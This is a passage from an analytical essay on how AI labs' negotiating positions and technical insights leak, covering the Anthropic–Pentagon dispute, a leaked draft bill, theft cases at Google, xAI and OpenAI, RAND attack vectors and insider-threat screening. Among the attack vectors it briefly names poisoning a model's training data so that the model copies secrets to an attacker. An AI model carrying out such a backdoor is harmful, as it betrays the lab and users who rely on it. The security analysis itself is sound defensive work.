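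Amodei had also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. He came close to stating Anthropic's reservation point, since the offers suggested that the company would rather lose the contract than give up the two restrictions. Michael had known this for months, so the court filing was more useful to rival labs and other agencies, which could now see how both men bargained.

The court file probably hurt the Pentagon more than Anthropic. Anthropic submitted Michael's "very close" email, which Judge Lin found hard to reconcile with Michael's description of the company two days earlier as an unacceptable security threat.

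The file also gave a fuller account of one of Michael's main complaints, made in his memo, that Anthropic had demanded an "approval role" in military operations. He later explained that he meant a meeting on 4 December, at which he says Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon to call in real time if it wanted an exception to a red line. Judge Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. If Michael's account is right, Anthropic had offered some flexibility, and he later used the offer as evidence that it wanted a veto. Negotiators who have read this will be more careful about offering exceptions.

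### Two thousand readers

Albergotti thought that Amodei's memo "would no doubt leak". A simple formula shows why this was a reasonable expectation. Suppose that each of *n* readers leaks a document with probability *p*, independently of the others. Each keeps quiet with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them do with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The chance of at least one leak is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

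If *p* is 0.1%, the chance is about 86% for 2,000 readers and 2% for 20. That value of *p* is assumed, since nobody has measured it for lab employees, and the result depends heavily on it.

| Chance that each reader leaks | 20 readers | 200 readers | 2,000 readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| 1% | 18% | 87% | almost 100% |

The assumption that readers act independently is also doubtful, because the same document can anger many of them at once. Suppose that one memo in ten is inflammatory and each reader has a 0.91% chance of leaking it, while the rest are dull and each reader has a 0.01% chance of leaking any given one. The average chance is still 0.1%. But with 2,000 readers, a dull memo leaks about 18% of the time and an inflammatory one almost always does. Across all memos the figure is about 26%, far below the 86% that the simple formula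 gives.

The number of readers can also affect *p*. A leaker among 2,000 readers is harder to identify than one among 20, so he may be more willing to take the risk. The formula also leaves out anyone to whom a recipient forwards the document.

Amodei could have sent his frank views to 20 people and a version fit for publication to everyone else. But he wanted his staff to understand the decision and to argue against OpenAI's account of it, and the publishable version would have made that harder. Staff also write many informal messages that nobody prepares for publication, and The New York Times published some staff messages in June 2026.

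### The draft bill of October 2026

Anthropic's next big leak came on 16 October, when Politico published details of a federal AI safety bill that the company had drafted. The draft had far fewer official recipients than the document leaked earlier. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said that it had gone to a small number of congressional offices before someone gave a version to the press. Congressional staff talk to reporters and lobbyists as part of their job, so each recipient was probably much more likely to leak than the average Anthropic employee. Nobody has publicly identified the source. If it was a congressional aide, the leak came from the other side of the negotiation, and tighter security at Anthropic would not have prevented it.

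Under the draft, the government could block only models that posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would need a federal judge's permission to block a model, and no other agency could halt one by itself, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. The bill would also override some state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure.

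Many supporters of regulation thought this was too weak. In June Anthropic had written that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in the House. He could see a case for limiting the government's emergency powers if one didn't trust the executive branch to use them responsibly. Anthropic's year of dealings with the Pentagon had given it reason for such distrust.

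The damage figures in Anthropic's text were already public. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had published a 269-page discussion draft in June that defined catastrophic risk with the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The combination of terms that Anthropic was prepared to propose in private was more revealing.

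A draft bill shows what a company is asking for, but not necessarily the least it would accept. Cimino said that the text left out some things Anthropic wanted, and that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any bill that didn't limit regulation. The draft therefore seems to have already included a concession, which its critics could see before Anthropic had got anything in return.

The company responded within two days. Cimino promised to revise the language on state laws, reconsider the risk thresholds and propose rules to stop labs from choosing the most lenient auditors, according to *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, had criticised the bill from the other direction, saying it could affect much of Silicon Valley and harm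 start-ups.

This leak did more for the public than the March memo had. State officials and policy experts could object to the text before Congress adopted any of it, and Anthropic agreed with some of their objections. The company lost control of its timing and lost the trust of some allies, but it might have lost those allies later if it had pushed an unpopular bill through.

### Other labs and governments

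OpenAI's private reasoning also became public in 2026, through internal emails from the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026) reproduces one that Altman sent to OpenAI's board on 1 October 2022. He wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, ideally before its rival Stability AI did so. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new efforts to raise money. This would have been useful to a regulator deciding how to treat freely available models in 2022, but by the time the email became public it was mostly of historical interest.

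OpenAI revealed its Pentagon terms much sooner, largely by announcing them. The Decoder reported that employees and the public objected to the contract, and that the company added stronger wording on surveillance the following Monday. Two days later, Connie LaRossa, OpenAI's head of US national security policy, said the terms of the safeguards were "still being negotiated". The Pentagon and OpenAI's rivals could therefore see that the company had changed its terms under public pressure while talks continued.

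Outsiders also learn about governments' drafts and internal discussions. In November 2025 the press obtained a draft of Trump's order against state AI laws about three weeks before he signed it. Under the order, states whose AI laws the administration considered too burdensome could lose federal broadband funding, so the leak gave state officials some time to prepare. Lobbyists also learned the contents of the May draft of the June 2026 order on testing. Albergotti's account that the White House wanted to de-escalate came from people involved in the discussions there. Anthropic could learn from it that at least some officials wanted a deal, though it could have been either leaked or planted deliberately.

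Anthropic accounts for most of the best-documented cases. Its lawsuits made Pentagon files public, and its public dispute with the government gave reporters more reason to look for documents. A lab that quietly accepts the government's terms leaves much less to find, so the number of cases isn't evidence that Anthropic leaks more than other labs.

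## How confidential technical information escapes

Technical secrets take more skill to use than Dario Amodei's leaked memo, which anyone who reads English could understand. In the best-known cases, they got out without a reporter's help. How they escape depends largely on whether the secret is a file or an idea.

### Files and ideas

A frontier model's weights are stored as a very large file. Labs seldom publish the size of their models, but a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, would take up two terabytes. A thief would need almost two days to copy it over a connection of 100 megabits per second. The lab can keep every copy on a few guarded servers and watch for large transfers.

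An insight can leave a lab without anyone copying a file. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of an idea that one person can explain to another in a 30-minute call. At normal speaking speed that is about 4,500 words, which would fit in an email. Some insights are much bigger, such as a complete system for training models that runs to tens of thousands of lines of code. But even those exist in more places than the weights do, including laptops, chat messages, design documents and the memories of the people who built them. A lab can't restrict what its staff remember in the way it can forbid them to keep weights on a laptop.

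A thief who has a model's weights can run and adapt the model at once, without doing any research. A stolen insight is of little use to someone without the chips, data and engineers to train a model, though he could sell it to someone who has them. But it can improve every later model its new owner trains. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Someone who stole this method before it was published would have had no model to run, but could have made every language model he trained much more usable.

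About every eight months from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance. At that rate, a developer whose techniques are two years out of date needs eight times as much computing power for the same result. Stolen techniques are therefore probably most useful to a country or company that has good engineers but can't get enough chips.

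The Chinese company DeepSeek is the usual example of how far good techniques can make up for limited hardware. Its V3 and R1 models did about as well as leading American ones on several tests, reportedly with a tenth of the computing power or less. But DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for computing covered only V3's final training run, and analysts estimate that the company has spent well over $500 million on hardware in total.

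A model's weights also reveal some of the techniques used to produce them, so someone who steals the weights may learn a few of those techniques.

### What makes an insight hard to keep

Suppose a lab has found a better way to clean its training text. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest judging how well the lab can protect such a discovery by the discovery's size, who has access to it, the medium that holds it, and how much of it outsiders can observe.

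One person can memorise a method for cleaning training text if it takes only three sentences to describe. Perhaps 40 people have to know it, because engineers must write the code, run it and check the results. The method also appears in the code, a design document and a slide shown to the company's leaders. A thief can target whichever of these people or records the lab guards least. Outsiders who use the finished model will probably learn little about how the lab cleaned its text. Other insights, such as the idea of a model that reasons at length before answering, are visible as soon as the product goes on sale. Researchers have also worked out part of the internal structure of OpenAI's models by sending them ordinary queries.

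The paper adds two properties that affect how much a thief would want the insight. Transferability is how easily the insight works on other models, tasks and hardware. Shelf life is how long it stays valuable, which can be a few weeks or several years.

It would be convenient if the most valuable insights were also the largest, but the authors found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend. The transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, rests on a fairly compact idea. Participants in their study said that something like it could get out through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. (Google published the transformer in 2017, so nobody had to steal it.)

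### What the experts thought attackers could do

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Twenty experts, ten in the room and ten working remotely in their own time, judged which attacks were feasible for which attackers and how well various defences would work. The researchers also interviewed eight experts and searched the literature for real cases.

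They identified 44 attack vectors in nine categories. An attack vector is a single technique, such as bribing an employee or exploiting a flaw in a program, and a real operation usually combines several. Four categories cover ways of running hostile code or getting past access controls. The other five are human intelligence, physical access, unusual access to data or networks, attacks through suppliers, and attacks on AI systems.

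The researchers took 38 of the vectors from RAND's 2024 study of how to protect weights and added six for insights. Five of the six new ones involve people talking, or attackers watching and listening:

- elicitation, which means drawing secrets out of someone through apparently innocent conversation
- what former employees know
- watching or listening from outside a building
- hidden recording devices inside it
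- reading over someone's shoulder

The sixth is to tamper with a model's training data so that the model later copies secrets to a place the attacker can reach.

The five attacker classes also come from the 2024 study. They describe operations by the approximate people, time and money behind them.

| Class | Staff | Time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
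| 2 | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, insiders |
| 4 | 100 people with varied skills | A year | Up to $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
| 5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, on their top priorities |

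Insiders don't fit this scheme very well. A disgruntled researcher doesn't have $1 million or ten colleagues to help him, but he already has access to the secrets. RAND put insiders in class 3 because a robust defence against them costs about as much as one against a criminal syndicate.

The participants consistently ranked human intelligence as the most serious threat. This category includes bribery, extortion, seduction and planting a spy as a job applicant, as well as employees accidentally giving away secrets in casual conversation or at conferences. According to the paper, technical controls alone can't deal with this.

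Even attackers in class 1 can use some routes, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems, former employees, tricking staff into handing over access, and tampering with the free software components that AI developers use. These routes mostly work because the defender has made a mistake. Compromising hardware before it reaches the lab is much harder for a small attacker, who would need physical access or a relationship with the manufacturer.

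These results are expert opinion. Nobody counted how often each route had led to a theft, and an attack can be feasible even if nobody tries it. The study also describes its rating scale in two ways. According to one chapter, the experts gave yes-or-no answers, which the researchers converted to a five-point scale. According to another, the experts rated feasibility from 1 to 5. A high score could therefore mean either that everyone thought an attack was possible or that they thought it was easy.

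The make-up of the panel matters too. It had three specialists in human-intelligence attacks and only one AI researcher, although AI researchers know best what their colleagues say to each other at conferences. On some questions, participants' answers varied with their professional background. Several from conventional cybersecurity doubted that soundproof rooms and shielded buildings were worth the money, while most from the intelligence world thought them essential. A different 20 people might have set different priorities, though participants agreed overwhelmingly about insiders and human intelligence.

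The workshop also took place almost a year before Anthropic launched Mythos, and the attacker classes are even older. These classes are based mainly on an attacker's staff and budget, but a lone amateur using a model that is good at hacking may now be able to do what used to take a professional several weeks. The main finding about people is probably still more reliable than the ratings for hackers, because better hacking tools don't make researchers more likely to reveal secrets in conversation.

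### Employees who take secrets with them

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the software for its supercomputing data centres. Prosecutors said that over about a year he uploaded more than 500 confidential files while secretly working for two Chinese start-ups, one of which he had founded, according to ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*. In December 2023, Google learned of some of the uploads and an investigator questioned him. Ding said he had wanted a record of his own work and did not intend to leave. He soon booked a one-way ticket to Beijing and resigned.

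In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft*. Judge Vince Chhabria later overturned the espionage convictions because the evidence did not establish that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, Business Today (2026) reported. The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution, plus a fine reported as $25,000 by Business Today and as $2,500 by Miller (2026) in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*.

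Google had given Ding access to the files for his job, so he didn't need to bribe anyone or hack in. Much of what he took described the infrastructure for training models rather than training techniques, so some of it may fall outside RAND's definition of an insight. According to one of his documents, his company just needed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform, but that would still have required a lot of hardware and engineering. Ding's sentence may not deter many other engineers, because it is shorter than January's verdict might have led them to expect.

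Unlike Ding, who left a trail by copying files, an employee who simply changes jobs may leave none. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, accusing him of copying confidential material about its model Grok before he took a job at OpenAI. A month later xAI also sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI was hiring xAI's staff to get xAI's secrets. OpenAI denied this and called the suit harassment.

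In February 2026 Judge Rita Lin, who also heard Anthropic's California case, dismissed an early version of xAI's complaint against OpenAI but let xAI amend it. She said xAI had alleged misconduct by its former employees but no facts showing that OpenAI had encouraged the thefts or used the stolen secrets. Labs will often have this problem, because their own logs may show what an engineer copied on his last day, but the rival has the evidence of what he did next.

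Much of what a departing engineer knows isn't in any file. He remembers which experiments failed, for example, and can save his new employer from repeating them. He may not realise this knowledge is a trade secret. California, where most AI labs are based, also refuses to enforce most agreements that would stop people joining a competitor. This is good for engineers, and probably for the spread of useful ideas, but it means insights regularly move between labs in ways nobody could call theft.

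### Break-ins and open doors

The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging systems early the previous year. The hacker took details about the company's technology from a forum where employees discussed their latest work, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

OpenAI told its employees and board about the hack in April 2023, but not the public or the FBI. Its executives believed that the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. If they were right, he probably belonged in one of RAND's two lowest classes of attacker, yet he still obtained material that a rival would have liked to read. What he did with it isn't publicly known.

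Confidential technical information sometimes escapes without an attacker. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, in a routine update, and copies spread online within hours. The company blamed human error and said that the release had exposed no customer data or passwords. The release did not include the model's weights, but it showed how Anthropic had built the surrounding software that lets the model use tools and work through long tasks. RAND counts techniques of this kind as insights, and they are relatively cheap to copy because using them does not require training a new model.

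Outsiders can also gain access through a supplier. In April, Bloomberg reported that a few unauthorised people had used Mythos through the systems of one of Anthropic's vendors. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that they had got beyond those systems. The incident was much less serious than a theft of the weights, because without the file these people could use the model only until Anthropic cut off their access. It was still awkward for Anthropic, which had restricted Mythos to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability.

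Labs are creating another way for information to leak as their engineers increasingly write code with AI assistants, some of which can read all of a company's code. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that such an assistant may suggest a technique to an engineer who has no permission to see the project it came from. This can happen even if the engineer isn't looking for the technique, and the engineer may never learn that it was secret.

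### Listening in

On 30 September 2026 OpenAI's security staff found an audio recorder hidden in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at the company, on 9 October, and prosecutors charged him with illegally using a device to intercept conversations. OpenAI fired him. He has pleaded not guilty, and his lawyer denies that the case involves any foreign plot, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026).

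The complaint alleges that Alfozan was not authorised to attend meetings in that room, according to The Tribune's *Saudi National OpenAI engineer arrested for installing covert audio device*. Executives used the room to discuss research, business strategy and the company's dealings with governments. Prosecutors say that executives met government officials there around the time someone installed the recorder, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office was in contact with*. Prosecutors also say that Alfozan had searched internally for information about OpenAI's meetings with Saudi officials, and that a member of the Saudi royal family had been urging him to join an AI project in his home country.

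The suggestion of espionage has since weakened. In November prosecutors told the court they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had spied, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government, according to the Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. On 24 November Judge Alex Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond. At the same hearing a prosecutor said that one device belonging to Alfozan held 540 recordings, and alleged that dozens of them were of OpenAI meetings. Investigators had also found trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer, the prosecutor said. How much this material matters depends partly on whether he had permission to keep it there.

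Prosecutors have since called Alfozan a flight risk and asked the judge to revoke his bond, while his lawyer says he has kept to every condition, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026). The trial is due to begin on 20 January, but the defence wants a delay.

In October OpenAI said it had no indications that the employee had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data, all of which someone would steal as files. A recorder in that room would instead have picked up what executives said about unreleased research and what they told each other before and after meetings with officials. Whoever listened to the recordings could have learned both a technical insight and the company's reservation point from the same meeting.

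Governments have bugged negotiations before. In 2004, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, Australian intelligence officers posed as aid workers renovating government offices in East Timor and hid listening devices in the cabinet room during talks on an oil treaty. Billions of dollars in revenue were at stake.

A spy can also follow the people who know the secrets. In November a US grand jury indicted a Russian national, Igor D'iu, over an alleged scheme to watch and gather information on a Silicon Valley technology and defence company. The charges, which are unproven, include acting as an agent of a foreign government and interstate stalking, according to the US Department of Justice's *Russian National Indicted for Acting as a Foreign Agent of Russia* (2026).

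### What negotiating adds

There is no well-documented case of a lab losing an important insight through its talks with a government, although the alleged bugging at OpenAI comes close. But negotiating makes several of the routes above easier to use, because the lab has to explain its technology to more people, often outside its buildings, and the staff best able to explain it know the most.

In a briefing on how long officials should test a new model, a conscientious official will ask what is new about it, which training methods might have produced dangerous abilities, and which tests it failed. A spy practising elicitation would ask much the same questions, so researchers can't tell the two apart by what they ask. Many researchers also come from a culture of open discussion and enjoy explaining their work to somebody who understands it. Even "we tried that and it didn't work" can save a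 rival months of work. An honest official may also repeat the answer to a dishonest colleague, or reveal it to another lab by asking why it hasn't tried the same thing.

Demonstrations give away less about how a model works, but they show what is possible. A rival who knows that a method has succeeded can invest in it with much more confidence. The risk is greater when the government invites several labs to the same meeting, because each lab shows its competitors whatever it shows officials. A presenter's screen can also accidentally reveal the name of an unannounced project or a few lines of code.

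Travel takes people and their devices away from the lab's own guards and networks. Negotiators discuss their next move in hotel rooms, cars and borrowed conference rooms. In 2018 security researchers disclosed flaws that could have let an attacker eavesdrop through control panels common in hotels and conference rooms. The host government may also control the building and the telephone network. A lab executive at a summit in Shenzhen therefore has some of the same problems as the Japanese delegation in Washington in 1921, and may also know technical secrets.

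Outside lawyers, lobbyists and translators need documents to do their work. A law firm drafting a testing agreement may hold a description of the unreleased model, a list of past incidents and the worst terms the lab would accept, perhaps all in one folder. Lawyers have a strong professional duty to keep these secret, but the lab's security team doesn't run the law firm's network, and a thief who can't get into the lab may find the firm easier to break into. RAND's list of attack vectors includes vendors with access to information and extra copies of sensitive data that are less secure than the original.

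The technical annexes to an agreement can also reveal confidential information, though less obviously. The main text can refer to "advanced models", but an annex has to define them. Suppose the lab proposes to define them by the computing power used in training. The officials object that better techniques will soon produce equally dangerous models with less. To answer them, the lab has to explain how quickly its techniques are improving, and perhaps which ones. The next draft is then more precise, but also more useful to a rival. A list of exclusions can reveal just as much. If the lab insists that evaluators may not examine one part of its training system, anyone who reads the draft will guess that something valuable is there.

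Both sides will probably be less careful about security once they have signed. But the technical explanations in the old drafts may still be useful to a thief years later, when copies could remain in the email archives of several agencies and law firms.

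## Finding and deterring insiders

Many of the thefts and leaks described so far involved somebody who already had a login. A lab can't lock out its own staff, so it has to make harm less tempting, notice it early or trace it afterwards. The most helpful approach depends on the person's motive.

### Why insiders do harm

Insiders fall into roughly six groups, and a control that stops one group may do nothing about another. The pairings below are rough judgments.

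| Insider | Example | What is likely to help | What is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | Emails a draft agreement to the wrong address | Training, software that blocks the message | Threats of punishment |
| Aggrieved | Copies files after missing a promotion | Fair treatment, prompt removal of access | Checks before hiring |
| Bought | Sells a training method to a rival | Access logs, rules that two people must open a file together | Awareness training |
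| Coerced | Hands over files to satisfy a blackmailer | Reporting of risky relationships, a safe way to confess | Harsher penalties |
| Planted | Joined the lab in order to steal | Strict limits on what one person can see | Comparison with his own past behaviour |
| Conscience-driven | Gives a safety finding to a newspaper | A trusted channel for concerns | Threats of dismissal |

Penalties can make an insider easier to coerce. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe how a spy persuades an employee to do something small and apparently harmless, then tells him it was a serious offence and threatens to report him unless he keeps cooperating. The threat works best at a lab that sacks people for any breach. If the employee could admit his mistake straight away and keep his job, the spy would have much less to threaten him with.

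A planted insider may be an unusually good applicant, because a foreign service can train him long before he applies. Software that flags changes in his behaviour won't help much if he has been copying files since his first week.

One person can fit in several rows. Somebody who feels cheated is easier to bribe, and a leaker who believes the public should know may also dislike his boss. Investigators often have little evidence of motive except the person's own account, given after he was caught.

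### The critical path

The best-known account of how an employee becomes a danger is the critical-path model. Shaw and Sellers, in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, published it in a CIA journal in 2015. They argue that four things tend to build up in roughly this order:

1. personal predispositions, such as a drinking problem, difficulty getting on with people, a history of breaking rules, or contacts with a hostile group
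2. stressors, such as a bereavement, debts or a bad performance review
3. behaviour that worries other people, such as security violations, rows with colleagues or unreported foreign travel
4. a bad response from the organisation, which may ignore the problem or make it worse

Very few employees go through all four. Even those who do may never cause harm, because a good manager or other help can take them off the path.

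One of the paper's examples is Chelsea Manning, the US Army analyst who gave WikiLeaks a huge number of classified documents in 2010. She had earlier posted a video of the inside of a secure facility on YouTube and had reacted violently to counselling about her performance. The Army demoted her, planned to discharge her and took away her weapon, but let her keep her access to classified information.

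Employers have the most control over the fourth step. One company dismissed its chief information officer for monitoring executives' communications. Several years later, he launched hacking attacks on the company. After he was caught, he said he did it because the company's security staff had treated him rudely and humiliated him. His explanation is self-serving, but being polite takes a company little effort.

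Some of the evidence for the model comes from a database of insider cases built by CERT, a cybersecurity centre at Carnegie Mellon University. Shaw and Sellers cite a preliminary, unpublished analysis of the database from 2010, which found that 78% of insiders had at least one bad experience at work, such as a poor review or a conflict, before they contacted a foreign government. By the time they handed over secrets, 92% had. The paper also reports that 80% of offenders had already come to their organisation's attention for things like lateness, arguments or security violations.

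These figures would be more useful if we knew how common such experiences are among innocent employees. Suppose that 60% of innocent employees also have a bad experience at work over a similar period. Such experiences would then be only about one and a half times as common among spies, and learning of one would raise the chance that an employee is a spy from, say, 1 in 1,000 to about 1.5 in 1,000.

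Cause and effect are also hard to separate. In another study that the paper cites, 20 of 24 convicted American spies had problems with alcohol, but nine said they drank more while they were spying. And all these data come from people who got caught, so they leave out calm, well-liked spies whom nobody ever suspected.

Shaw and Sellers write that normal and well-adjusted people don't commit hostile insider acts. This is doubtful for leakers, because the definition they use covers anyone who harms national security interests through an unauthorised disclosure. A well-adjusted official who gives a newspaper evidence of wrongdoing could easily fall under it. They concede that nobody has firmly established that methods like theirs can predict who will act. Their model is probably more useful for deciding how to treat a troubled employee than for finding a spy among thousands of people.

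### A programme, step by step

RAND's five insight security levels (ISLs) are sets of protections for algorithmic insights, and each level matches the attacker class with the same number. ISL3 should therefore stop most criminal groups and ordinary insiders, and ISL4 should stop most foreign intelligence agencies. Each level includes all the protections of the levels below it.

| Level | Main measures against insiders |
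|---|---|
| ISL2 | Security training, exit procedures for departing staff, protected reporting for whistleblowers |
| ISL3 | Screening of new hires, behavioural analytics, data-loss prevention, spot checks, document watermarks |
| ISL4 | Duty rotation, travel rules, relationship reporting, searches on leaving secure rooms, per-user markers in data, canary traps |
| ISL5 | Government clearance or its equivalent for some staff, tighter travel restrictions, no remote work on insights, possibly housing on site |

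The first step is screening, in which a commercial or government service checks an applicant's background for signs of risk. Screening finds only what is on record. In one study that Shaw and Sellers cite, 30% of the insiders who attacked computer systems in critical industries had significant earlier violations, such as arrests. The other 70% would presumably have passed that part of the check.

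Once someone joins, the lab records which sensitive systems they use and when. At ISL3, an administrator gets special access only for a stated task, and the access expires automatically. Logs seldom prevent a theft, but investigators can use them to reconstruct one. An administrator who steals might also edit the logs, so at ISL4 the lab keeps the most important ones on media that nobody can overwrite.

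Behavioural analytics software learns each user's normal activity and raises an alert when it changes. For example, it would flag an engineer who usually opens 20 files a day but opens 400 on a Sunday. The engineer may be stealing files or working to meet a Monday deadline. Theft is harder to detect when it is spread over a long period. Linwei Ding's 500-odd uploads from Google over about a year averaged roughly two per working day. AI agents with broad access to a company's systems now raise a similar problem.

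Data-loss prevention tools scan emails, uploads and other transfers for protected material and block or quarantine anything suspicious. RAND pairs them with a ban on USB drives and limits on screenshots and copying text between programs. At ISL4, the operating system marks sensitive files and anything made from them, so a renamed extract is still recognisable. These measures don't stop anyone from photographing a screen, which is one reason ISL4 also bans personal phones from secure areas.

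Compulsory holidays and duty rotation are based on an old idea from banking. Somebody hiding a fraud often has to be there every day to keep it hidden, and a colleague who takes over their work for two weeks may notice it. In a lab's negotiating team, however, a replacement has to learn the company's reservation point to do the job, so each rotation adds another person who could reveal it.

Under RAND's travel rules, staff who know sensitive insights need approval before they visit high-risk countries. Those with access to the most sensitive insights must also disclose any relationship that could create a conflict of interest or expose them to coercion. At ISL5, a lab might forbid some staff to travel to certain places. If a lab barred its best-informed researchers from visiting China, any executives who attended a summit in Shenzhen would have to go without them.

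When someone leaves the company, it should promptly cancel their accounts, take back its devices, confirm that they have deleted company data from their personal accounts, and remind them what they have promised to keep secret. RAND puts these exit procedures at ISL2 because they are cheap and any company can follow them. ISL4 adds physical searches of people leaving a secure workspace at the end of the day. Few software engineers have worked anywhere with that rule, and some would probably refuse to.

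### What US law requires

Companies that hold classified US information, known as cleared contractors, must run an insider-threat programme. *§ 117.7 Procedures*, in the online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), requires them to gather, combine and report information that points to an insider threat, and to appoint a senior official to run the programme.

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which oversees contractors' security for the Pentagon, summarised the minimum standards in its *Industrial Security Letter* of May 2026. The company must have a written plan. The senior official must be a US citizen with a clearance at the same level as the facility's. Every cleared employee must have insider-threat training before seeing anything classified, and again every year. The company must include the programme in its annual self-inspection, and DCSA checks that it complies.

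The company and its cleared employees must also report events that indicate an insider threat, according to eCFR's *§ 117.8 Reporting requirements*. ExecutiveGov noted that the rules incorporate a directive requiring cleared staff to report foreign travel and contacts. The standards include monitoring users on any classified computer system, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Insider Threat Program for Licensees*. The commission applies the same standards to the nuclear companies it licenses.

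A lab with a clearance, which Anthropic obtained before its dispute with the Pentagon, must therefore already do some of what RAND places at ISL3 and ISL4. But these duties cover classified information, so a researcher who has no clearance but knows both an unreleased training method and the company's reservation point may fall outside nearly all of them.

The rules also require contractors to give federal investigators, on request, relevant personnel files, supervisors' files and insider-threat records on the person under investigation. That is reasonable in a spy case, but less comfortable for a lab that is negotiating with or suing the same department.

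The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency identified thousands of incidents in 2023 that probably involved foreign attempts to get secrets from industry, according to GAO (2026), Congress's audit office. The threats the report describes include hacking and the exploitation of business deals, so this is not a count of disloyal employees. The National Industrial Security Program (NISP) may soon change, and NISPPAC (2026), a report of a March meeting of the government's advisory committee on contractor security, mentions a planned modernisation called "NISP 2.0".

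### Five insiders among 5,000 staff

Even a very accurate test will mostly flag innocent people when real insiders are rare. Suppose that a lab has 5,000 staff and that five of them are stealing from it. The lab has software that flags 90% of real insiders and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else. (All these figures are invented, and real software is probably much worse.)

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
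|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders | 4.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Everyone else | about 50 | about 4,945 | 4,995 |

The software flags about 54 people, of whom 4.5 on average, or about 8%, are guilty. If there were only one real insider, fewer than 2% of those flagged would be guilty. The lab doesn't know how many insiders it has, so it can't be sure which figure applies.

Frequent testing often makes this worse. If the software checks everyone monthly and its mistakes fall on different people each time, it will wrongly flag about 570 of the 4,995 innocent employees at least once in a year. Making the test stricter reduces false flags but misses more insiders. A version that wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent staff and catches only half of the insiders would flag about 7.5 people, a third of them guilty.

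A flag is therefore a reason to look further, and a second stage of review needs new evidence to determine which of the 54 people matter. If the software flagged someone for downloading 400 files on a Sunday, a reviewer who finds the same log alarming has added nothing. The reviewer could instead ask whether the person has just changed projects and check whether the files left the company.

The new evidence also has to be strong. After the first test, the odds are about 11 to 1 that a flagged person is innocent. To make guilt as likely as innocence, the reviewer needs evidence that is 11 times as likely to turn up if the person is guilty as if they are innocent. To be 95% sure of guilt, the reviewer needs evidence that is about 211 times as likely. A bad mood, a divorce and a trip abroad won't come close to that, even together, but an unauthorized copy of the training code in a personal account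 might.

Shaw and a colleague have turned the critical-path model into a scoring application, and a new case takes about two hours to score, according to CREST Security Review (2024). At that rate, one reviewer would need nearly three working weeks to score the 54 people, and a new list every month would take up most of the reviewer's time. Colleagues have complained that the application is too slow, and a hurried reviewer might simply trust the software that produced the list.

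Reviewers should begin with steps that do little harm to an innocent person. They can check for an ordinary explanation without telling the person's manager about the suspicion, which may otherwise count against the person in later promotion decisions. They should also limit how many people know about the case. Suspending someone's access for a week may be sensible when there is evidence of copying, but a lab that did this after every flag would suspend eleven innocent people's access for each guilty person's.

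### Tracing a leak

After a leak, the lab has to work out which of the people with access was responsible. Two techniques make copies of a document traceable. A watermark is a visible or hidden mark that links a copy to its recipient. A canary trap gives each recipient a slightly different text, so that the wording of a leaked copy shows who received it.

A canary trap needs only a few differences between copies. If the author chooses between two wordings in each of 11 places, he can make 2,048 distinct versions, enough for everyone who received Dario Amodei's memo in March. But the newspaper has to print all 11 to identify the leaker. If it quotes a passage with only four of them, about 125 of 2,000 recipients remain under suspicion.

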